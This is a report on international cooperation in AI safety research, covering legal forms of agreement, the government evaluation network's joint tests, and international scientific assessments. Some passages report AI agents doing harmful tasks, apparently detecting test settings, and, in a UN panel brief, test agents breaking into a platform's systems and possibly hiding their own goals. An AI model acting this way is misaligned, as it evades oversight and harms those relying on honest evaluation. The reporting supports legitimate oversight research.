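# Keeping international research on AI safety going: agreements, funding, membership and the way back after a country leaves

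## What does joint AI safety research between countries consist of?

AI safety research is work to understand, measure and reduce the harm that advanced AI systems could do. The harm can come from misuse, as when a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, or from malfunction, as when a system acts against its operators' wishes. Much of the research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies and universities do a large share of it. Since 2023, several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. These institutes do part of their work jointly.

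Almost none of this cooperation is based on a treaty. Countries work together through summits, short memorandums between ministries, a network of ten members, and reports that scientists from many countries write together. Governments have made much more binding commitments in other branches of science. European particle physics has had a treaty and a common budget since 1954, and the European Union lets countries outside it pay into its research programme and compete for the grants.

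*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides technical AI safety research into four areas. Risk assessment means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. Development means building systems that do what their designers specified, and checking that they do. Control means watching a system after release and stepping in when it goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for failures, for instance by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The group made resilience a separate area only in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough.

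### Why governments share the work

Some of the harm from AI crosses borders. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Open-weight models are the clearest example, because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and cannot withdraw them afterward. Bengio and colleagues put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that holds, a dangerous ability that testers in one country find in a closed model could appear within about a year in a model that anyone can download and whose safeguards a determined user can remove.

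Cost is another reason to collaborate. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or of whether its safeguards hold. Each new model needs its own evaluations, which use computing power and the time of scarce specialists. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a guide by France's national institute for AI evaluation for testers who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), also published by the UK Government, ten countries and the EU proposed exchanging evaluations and data sets or building them jointly. The saving is probably smaller than it looks, because the same governments asked for "reproducible" evidence, and reproducing results also costs money. Partners can split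 the preparation: designing the tasks, writing the code and learning how to get a model's best performance out of it.

Joint research also involves making test results comparable. Suppose institutes in two countries test one model on the same biology questions and get scores of 40 and 65 per cent. The gap could come from the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts or the strictness of the grader, and a minister reading both reports could not tell which. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the ten-member group of government institutes, sensibly recommends that testers always grade answers with the same criteria and the same graders, but vary how they obtain the answers to suit the purpose. Testers comparing two models under identical conditions hold the prompts and settings fixed, while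 testers trying to find the most that one model can do have to adapt the prompts to it, because a badly suited prompt reveals little about its limits. Two institutes can therefore interpret each other's results only if they have first agreed on what they are trying to learn. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes the same case for governance in general, arguing that without comparable test conditions, one evaluation can hardly serve companies, regulators and foreign partners at once.

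Joint safety research has to happen between countries that compete in AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that some safety knowledge gives a rival little advantage, and they point to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information on aviation safety. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which limits joint research because some of the most informative tests need deep access to a company's model.

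### Four kinds of joint work

Of the four, assessing the evidence is the oldest in AI. Scientists from many countries read the research and write down what it supports. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in doing this for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser, but the experts made the final decisions on the content. The UK has a larger role than the other countries. It commissioned the report and houses its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

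Joint work also includes setting priorities for future research. This produces an agenda that funders and laboratories can follow or ignore. The main example is the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries met in May 2026, and the steering committee included professors from Berkeley and from Tsinghua University in Beijing. One priority they agreed on is designing evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

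Joint testing requires institutes to agree on procedures as well as conclusions. It ranges from swapping methods to running the same test on the same model and comparing results. This work is still at an early stage, and the Network's first guidance covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of AI agents and of how much a model helps a human attacker, which would tell a government much of what it would most want to know.

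The last kind is jointly funded research, which is the least developed kind in AI. Partners more often share resources than transfer money. Under the UK Government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, for example, the British institute agreed to share its priority access to a national computing facility with its Canadian counterpart for joint projects. Part of the problem is free-riding, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists among the obstacles to cooperation on safety. A country that contributes nothing can still download the International AI Safety Report. Grant programmes avoid this by funding only researchers in participating countries, so they need rules about which countries have joined.

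### Five legal forms, from loosest to tightest

A summit declaration is a text that governments endorse at a meeting. The most recent large one is the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the official text with 92 endorsers, including the United States, China and the EU. Fortune, in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), called it nonbinding, and for the most part the endorsers only "take note" of voluntary initiatives. One declaration does little to constrain the next. At Bletchley in 2023, governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but the word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi text.

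A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between governments or institutes that is not legally binding. The UK Parliament's guide to procedure describes its commitments as political, not legal. Officials choose their wording to avoid making it binding. For example, the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia's practice concluding less than treaty status instruments* reserves the word "agreement" for treaties. Two-country memorandums on AI safety have multiplied since the UK and the United States made the first in April 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists Singapore and Canada among the countries that have since signed one with the UK. Australia and Canada also have one, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence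 safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). In it, the two countries' departments gave themselves 180 days to write a joint workplan, excluded classified information, and ruled out taking disputes to court.

The Network is an informal network, meaning a standing group with members and meetings but no legal personality. Its 2024 mission statement, issued under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, sets out four areas of work and qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". On paper this is looser than the Australian-Canadian memorandum, which at least has a notice period, but the Network belongs higher on the scale because it is multilateral. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) follows a standard definition of multilateralism as three or more states coordinating under general principles.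 A government that leaves the Network lets down nine other members, rather than the one partner it would have in a bilateral memorandum.

Association is a legally binding agreement by which a non-EU country pays into the EU's seven-year research funding programme, and its researchers then compete on equal terms with EU researchers in the parts the agreement covers. The UK joined the current programme, Horizon Europe, through the UK Government's *Decision No 1/2023 of the Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2024. That decision depends on the wider trade agreement between the UK and the EU. According to the UK Government's summary of the trade agreement, most areas have separate termination clauses, so one part can end without the rest.

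The closest form of cooperation is an organisation with its own treaty, staff and budget. For example, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) established CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members must pay contributions set by a formula, known as assessed contributions.

| Form | Example | Whom it binds | Who pays | How a member leaves |
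|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Nobody in law | Nobody; the text has no budget | No rule; a government just stops acting on it |
| Memorandum of understanding | Australia and Canada, 2026 | Two departments, politically only | Each side covers its own costs | Six months' written notice |
| Informal network | The Network, 2024 | Institutes, within their own mandates | No common budget in the founding statement | No rule; an institute stops turning up |
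| Association | UK in Horizon Europe, 2024 | The EU and the associated country, in law | The associated country, every year | Formal termination, or the programme ends |
| Treaty organisation | CERN, 1954 | Member states, in law | Members, on a scale tied to national income | Written notice; membership ends with the following financial year |

Loose arrangements are faster to set up. The Network launched on 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul statement that proposed it. CERN took about two and a half years to get from its founders' first provisional agreement, signed in February 1952, to a permanent convention, which came into force in September 1954. The most advanced AI changes within months, so a wait that long is a serious drawback. This partly explains why governments started with a loose arrangement.

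### What counts as lasting

An agreement can stay in force while nothing happens under it. The Australian-Canadian memorandum has no end date and creates no expectation that either side will spend anything extra, so it could remain in force for decades without a single joint experiment. Researchers can also keep working together through a gap between agreements if someone at home pays them. Whether an agreement is in force is therefore a poor measure of whether joint research has kept going. A better test has three parts.

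Joint AI safety research is ongoing if three things continue. The first is funding, which includes payments, signed grants and staff in post, but not a pledge for a later year until someone honours it. The second is the movement of people and data between partners, through secondments, shared computing time, and test results that reach the other side. The third is that members still take part after a change of government. This matters because, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cooperation on safety needs years or decades of commitment, and elections bring in leaders who may care more about competitiveness.

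Britain and the United States have both kept taking part in joint work on AI safety after a change of government. The UK Government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the British-American memorandum of April 2024, and within ten months voters had replaced both governments that made it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute still listed the United States among the Network's ten members, the same ten as at the launch. NIST, the American standards agency, also published the group's agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. These sources don't show whether funding also continued, and the members had by then removed "safety" from the group's name.

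Cooperation can lapse when a member leaves. The departure is visible and has a known date, and the other members can use the notice period to adjust. That period is six months for Canada or Australia, and between one and two years at CERN, depending on when in the year the notice arrives.

A member may also stay but stop contributing. This is hard to detect in looser forms of cooperation, where members owe nothing, but a treaty can define it. Under the CERN convention, a state loses its vote once its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current and previous years combined, unless the other members accept that the cause was beyond its control. A two-thirds majority can also end the membership of a state that fails to meet its obligations.

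Finally, an agreement may expire with no successor ready. This is especially a risk for countries associated with the EU's research programmes, which run for seven years at a time. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, and every associated country then needs new terms for the 2028–2034 programme. CERN's founders faced the same problem with their provisional agreement. They signed an extension on 30 June 1953, one day before the permanent convention opened for signature, and it had to cover almost fifteen months of ratification.

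## What does the network of government AI safety institutes do, and what keeps it together?

The Network's founders set no end date, so it does not expire as an EU research programme does. It lasts as long as its ten government institutes keep taking part. They meet about twice a year, usually alongside a larger conference or summit. Between November 2024 and July 2025 they published three joint tests of AI models. Since then they have mostly written guidance on how to test them.

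### From Seoul to Seoul

Institutes from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco in November 2024 to start the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the Seoul Statement of Intent had proposed in May. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: sharing research, building common testing practices, agreeing on how to interpret test results, and bringing in countries at all levels of development. The United States took the first chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the members left other matters, including governance, structure and how often to meet, for discussion at the San Francisco meeting.

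The same fact sheet gives a total of more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text. None of it went into a shared fund. The United States promised $3.8 million through its aid agency USAID, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia's science agency about $1.4 million a year, each to spend through its own programmes. Private funders promised the remaining $4.25 million. The total counts only one year of the Korean and Australian money, so the full amount promised was larger. But the biggest single pledge for the first year came from USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

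The American role was in doubt from the start. In the week of the launch, about a fortnight after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the software trade association SIIA described the future of the US institute as unclear. But the Americans stayed, and in December 2025 they hosted the members in San Diego. There the group took its present name, which omits the word "safety", and the UK took on the new role of coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute has described this as a role for 2026, without naming a successor.

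In February 2026 the members published a list of eight points they agreed on about testing, and in July 2026, in Seoul again, they released their first full guidance. The next topic is AI agents, models that use tools such as a browser or an email account to carry out a task in several steps.

### How a joint test works

The institutes have run one joint test of agents, and it shows the procedure well because they had corrected some mistakes from two earlier tests. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity.

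For the fraud and leaks strand, the team first collected tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that anyone can use. Many were written for chatbots as questions about how to do something, so the team had to reword them as instructions for an agent to do it. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on phishing and impersonation. The team also built simulated tools so that an agent trying to move stolen money would not move real money.

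The institutes then translated everything into eight languages, and native speakers checked the results. The tools were harder to translate than the tasks. If a translator changes a name in a task but not in the tool that looks it up, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Some of these errors got through because nobody could test every translated function.

Singapore's institute ran the tasks on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and saved a full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer. Two other AI models graded the runs as pass or fail, and so did people at the participating institutes, each working in a language they knew. The organisers kept the models' grades off the main marking sheet to avoid influencing the human graders. Participants had asked for this change after the previous test.

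One task told an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. An agent passes a malicious task like this only if it refuses to do any part of it. In one answer, the agent went ahead and then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It had apparently worked out that the setting was artificial, so it might have acted differently in a real one.

At the end, the institutes compared the human and automated grades, discussed the borderline cases and wrote up the lessons. Most participants in this strand worked on outputs that Singapore sent them and never ran a model themselves.

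### What the three tests found

| Joint test | Leading institutes | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and academic knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; Mistral Large alone for cybersecurity | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm, in up to ten languages; 40 hacking tasks and over 130,000 cybersecurity prompts |
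| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and leaks), UK (cybersecurity) | Two unnamed models in each strand | 156 fraud and leak tasks in each of nine languages; two public sets of hacking tasks |

The 2024 pilot checked whether three teams would get the same result from the same test. They gave one model the same maths problems, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. Singapore's team scored it at 89.9 per cent, the UK's at 94.8 and the United States' at 96.4. The teams swapped code, read the transcripts together and found that the scores differed because of how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. With those fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

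On the reading test, each team chose its own prompts to see how much the choice affected the score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported a score of 82.7 out of 100 for the American team, which had spent extra time tuning its prompts, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80, the same model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the other two.

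All ten members had some part in the February 2025 test, though the Americans only commented on the cybersecurity results. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts for the cybersecurity strand in advance, which made the review faster, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The language strand tested whether a model's safeguards still work when the user isn't writing in English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found the safeguards slightly weaker in other languages, with safety scores within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. The average scores don't show that in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

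Automated grading was also less reliable than the averages suggested. The model grading the answers disagreed with human graders more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, so the problem is not confined to languages with little training data. Some human graders were inconsistent too, grading the same answer differently the second time they saw it.

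Nine members took part in the July 2025 test of agents, but the United States did not. On average, one agent passed 46 per cent of the fraud and leak tasks and the other passed 23 per cent, far below the scores for chatbots five months earlier. Seah and colleagues cautiously suggest that agents may be harder to make safe. The comparison calls for even more caution because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or doing it badly, as well as by doing harm.

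In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A low pass rate therefore reflects both unsafe behaviour and inability to do the task, and failures from inability should become less common as models improve.

The test also used only 156 tasks per language. Chance alone gives a 46 per cent pass rate a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so only the larger gaps between languages mean much. Outsiders cannot rerun the test to check the results because the institutes withheld the models' names.

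One automated grader disagreed with people on about 23 per cent of the tasks and the other on about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were too lenient. One typical error was to pass an agent that had started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. France's institute rewrote the grader's instructions because the original version told it to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. Korea's institute varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect.

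Temperature did have an effect in the cybersecurity strand. One of the two models became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other barely changed, so settings that suit one model can understate another's ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* also reports that the agents ran into software faults on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A tester who looked only at the final score might have mistaken a broken test environment for a weak model. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes.

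This was the largest joint test so far, and as of October 2026 it was also the last that the Network had published.

### What evaluators should do under the 2026 guidance

The members wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. Many of its recommendations address problems that arose in the joint tests. Evaluators should first write down why they are running the test and define exactly what it measures. When they then choose a benchmark, they should check whether every leading model already scores near the top, which would make it too easy to distinguish between them, and whether its questions were in a model's training data, which would inflate that model's score.

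The most concrete recommendation of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is to split an evaluation's questions into three groups: a handful for exploring, typically 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Nobody should look at the last group until the tuning is over. Otherwise an evaluator can adjust the prompts until they suit those particular questions, and report a score that the model would not reach on new ones.

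Evaluators should also check automated graders against human judgement on a sample. They should record the model version, the company hosting it and all settings, since the same model can have different abilities on different hosts. They should start with small runs. Afterwards they should read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online, and report any remark by the model that it is being tested.

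This is mostly good laboratory practice, much of it based on a draft by NIST. It is voluntary, and the members left open which steps an evaluator short of money could skip. It leaves out safeguards and agents, which the institutes had already tested together in 2025. It also leaves out how to interpret results, one of the four aims in 2024.

Some of the gaps are under discussion. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members listed five unsettled questions, and several members have since published papers on them. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole product instead of the model inside it. Canada's institute argued in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker, such as test questions on chemical weapons. These papers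 each come from a single institute, and the Network as a whole has not adopted them.

### Who keeps it running

None of the Network's founding documents provides for a secretariat, a budget, or rules for joining and leaving. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommended a central body to manage admissions, draft terms of reference and raise money, which suggests that the Network had no such body. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* also proposed a secretariat, along with different levels of membership. The British coordinator is the closest the Network has to either proposed body.

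Singapore and the UK have contributed most to the network's three joint tests. Both led and ran models in all three, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which used the test reports to record what each member did. Australia ran models in two tests, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU each did so in one. Canada and Kenya ran none, according to the published record.

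This division of labour is efficient. Singapore could not have checked Farsi or Kiswahili answers as well without Canadian and Kenyan speakers, and Kenya had its fraud tasks tested on two AI agents without paying for computing. But Kenya has no documented way to repeat the test, and it did not design the grading. Adan and colleagues think this kind of participation can entrench dependence. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the reports whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully.

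The arrangement also makes the Network fragile. Tests could continue without a member that only translates, but if Singapore or the UK left, the Network would lose the people, software and experience it uses to run them. The UK has the money to continue for now. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts government backing for the UK institute at £360 million in total, compared with about $10 million for the American one this year alone. The gap in annual funding is therefore smaller than these figures suggest, but still wide.

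The main reason no member has left is probably that membership requires so little. A member owes no fee, can skip a test, as the United States did, and can come back at the next meeting. No country has joined either. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that it will work with international partners, but there is no published procedure for joining the Network. India has an institute and is also outside the Network, although the 2025 test of agents included Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which automated grading was least reliable.

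### What went with the word "safety"

The national institutes changed first. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST later removed "safety" from its research consortium's name as well, and made promoting American AI technology part of its work.

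The research changed less. The British institute still tries to get models to explain how to make biological weapons, and it reports the weaknesses it finds to the AI companies. NIST's renamed consortium restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Both governments kept the research on catastrophic misuse and dropped or played down other topics.

One view is that the Network's new name kept the United States in, and the timing fits. The Americans contributed little in February 2025 and nothing to the July test, which came a few weeks after Lutnick's order. In December they hosted the meeting that confirmed the new name, and NIST's draft then became a main source for the guidance. In February 2026 NIST credited CAISI with founding the Network and said the United States takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An administration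 with those aims would find it easier to defend spending on measurement than on safety. Still, the order of events does not prove that the new name was a condition of American participation.

The opposing view is that the members gave up the purpose of the cooperation to keep it going. Since the renaming they have published no joint test, and their guidance covers how to measure what models can do but leaves safeguards for later. The July 2025 test also weakens the case for giving up much to keep the United States in the network, because the other nine members ran their largest exercise without it.

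The evidence for this second view is stronger on the Network's output than on its purpose. The 2024 pilot was already about method, and its organisers said they were not aiming for safety findings, so "measurement" is a fair description of what the Network had been doing. Joint experiments have disappeared, but their decline began before the name changed. Whether American membership is worth a narrower remit depends largely on whether it helps the other institutes get access to American companies' models. The Network's own tests have not needed that access so far. A fourth joint test that included the Americans and covered safeguards would be good evidence that only the name had changed.

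### The two-country agreements underneath

Some of the closer cooperation is between pairs of countries. The British and American institutes began joint testing under their 2024 memorandum, before the Network existed. The UK has since signed a memorandum with Australia that provides for joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. These agreements would remain if the Network stopped meeting.

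The UK and Canada have gone furthest in renewing their partnership. They announced the first version in May 2024 and a new one on 13 October 2026, after both countries had changed prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work.

First, the two governments will work on compatible security standards, so that a practice accepted in one country can count in the other, and will choose priorities for common international standards. This could save companies from proving the same thing twice, and it gives test results a use outside the laboratory.

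Second, the governments will share lessons on making their own societies more resilient, and will pass sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. This matters because the institutes do not all have access to the same models. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. If the company's terms allow it, the British institute could share its findings with Canada long before Canada could test such a model itself.

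The third area is technical cooperation. The partners commit to regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, emerging risks and testing methods. They will only explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would move people and data between the two institutes. After more than two years of partnership, the announcement still gives no date, budget or number of posts for either.

Coordinated evaluations would be a change for Canada, whose institute translated, graded and analysed results in the Network's tests but has no record of running a model. Two institutes could each test the same model and compare scores, as the three teams did in the 2024 pilot, instead of following the Network's approach of having one institute run everything. When the scores differ, they could look for the cause.

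The use of Five Eyes also divides the Network. Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States belong to both groups, but the other six Network members (France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the EU) are outside the channel that the UK and Canada plan to use for their most sensitive findings.

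## How do scientists from many countries agree on the evidence and the priorities?

The findings that the UK and Canada plan to share through Five Eyes will reach only a few governments. The rest rely on published research, and there is far more of it than most ministries can read or judge. Scientists now sort through it for them in three international processes, none of which involves running experiments. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI assess what existing research supports, while the Singapore Consensus lists priorities for future research.

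### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for this report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, the 2025 edition drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. The next edition came out in February 2026.

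The government nominees only advise. A team of more than 30 people, most of them from universities and research institutes, writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to the government nominees, to a group of senior scientists, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. For the 2026 edition, 18 companies sent comments, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to adopt, so a government or company can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. That is slower, but it makes it harder for a government to disown a sentence later.

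The UK provides most of the support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name 14 secretariat staff, of whom nine work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version, for reasons that are unclear. The number of countries and organisations behind the report fell only from 33 to 32, and the report lost little expertise, since researchers at MIT, Stanford and Princeton still helped to write it. But the US government has more influence than any other over the leading AI companies, so its absence matters more than the loss of one backer normally would.

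Much of the 2026 edition is about how patchy the evidence is. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, there is good evidence that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how often. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. Testing has also become less reliable because models can more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

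The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition. The team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves a gap if the UN panel stops.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. In July, the UN panel cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, agents will handle tasks roughly three to eight times as long by the time the next edition appears. Bengio's team published two short updates between the 2025 and 2026 editions to try to keep up.

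### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one report a year, and briefs on particular topics when they see a need. They do not recommend policies or cover military AI.

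The Secretary-General chose 40 names from about 2,600 candidates after an open call, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The rules allow at most two members from the same country or employer, exclude UN staff, and require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Company employees may serve, and one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each.

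The Assembly then had to approve the list. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and on 12 February 2026 the list passed by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. So the United States objected to having such a body at the UN at all, and replacing a few members would not have resolved its objection.

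The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It told the Secretary-General to provide staff from existing resources and invited donations, which the UN must make public. Three of the 193 member governments (Germany, Japan and Spain) and the private Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or help in kind. In the panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without their support.

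The members wrote that preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They worked by "broad consensus", so no member had to agree with every point. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific support. This caution makes the findings harder to attack, but it can also leave out a serious risk that experts still disagree about.

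Governments cannot edit the text, but they can question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year and give the panel new tasks. The panel also presents its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue would begin to "turn science into shared action" (United Nations, 2026).

The preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, and its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety, so it gives less space to the most advanced models than Bengio's other report. The most useful part for planning research is the list of questions the panel could not answer confidently. For instance, AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel could not judge how likely this is to lead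 to a deliberately caused pandemic. The panel also counted more than 40 kinds of AI governance measure and found little evidence on whether they work.

The panel showed that it could work faster than a yearly cycle when it published a brief on 21 September about a recent incident. During a test by OpenAI between May and July, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two interpretations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide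 what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Presenting both interpretations is a good way to handle disagreement, because governments can see which conclusions depend on which interpretation.

The panel and the International AI Safety Report are not fully independent. Bengio leads both, two other panel members advised on the report's 2026 edition, and the panel cites that edition when explaining the evidence dilemma. A government should therefore not count agreement between the two as two separate confirmations.

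### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore government organised the meetings behind the Singapore Consensus, most recently on 18 and 19 May 2026. A 14-member steering committee, which included an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, oversaw the text. The authority ran the secretariat with two non-profits, Beijing-based Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei took part.

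The organisers updated the 2025 text, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and other recent research agendas. They sent the draft to the committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. Nobody voted and no government signed the result. "Consensus" here means that a passage remained after the comments, so a reader cannot tell whether a participant agreed with it or just did not object.

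Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make societal resilience a separate research area and sort the priorities into seven policy topics: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. This lets a health ministry or a research funder find its part of the agenda. On biological weapons, for example, they recommend "uplift studies", which measure how much a model improves a would-be attacker's abilities, and filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data. On AI-generated images of child abuse, they think the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it.

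A new companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The organisers added the report because companies had begun using agents widely before anyone had settled how to supervise them.

The participants compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, reasoning that a serious accident anywhere can turn the public against a technology everywhere, so a company gains when its competitor is safe. They suggest sharing risk thresholds (the levels of danger at which a developer has agreed to act), evaluations, risk-management standards and ways to check that others are keeping their promises.

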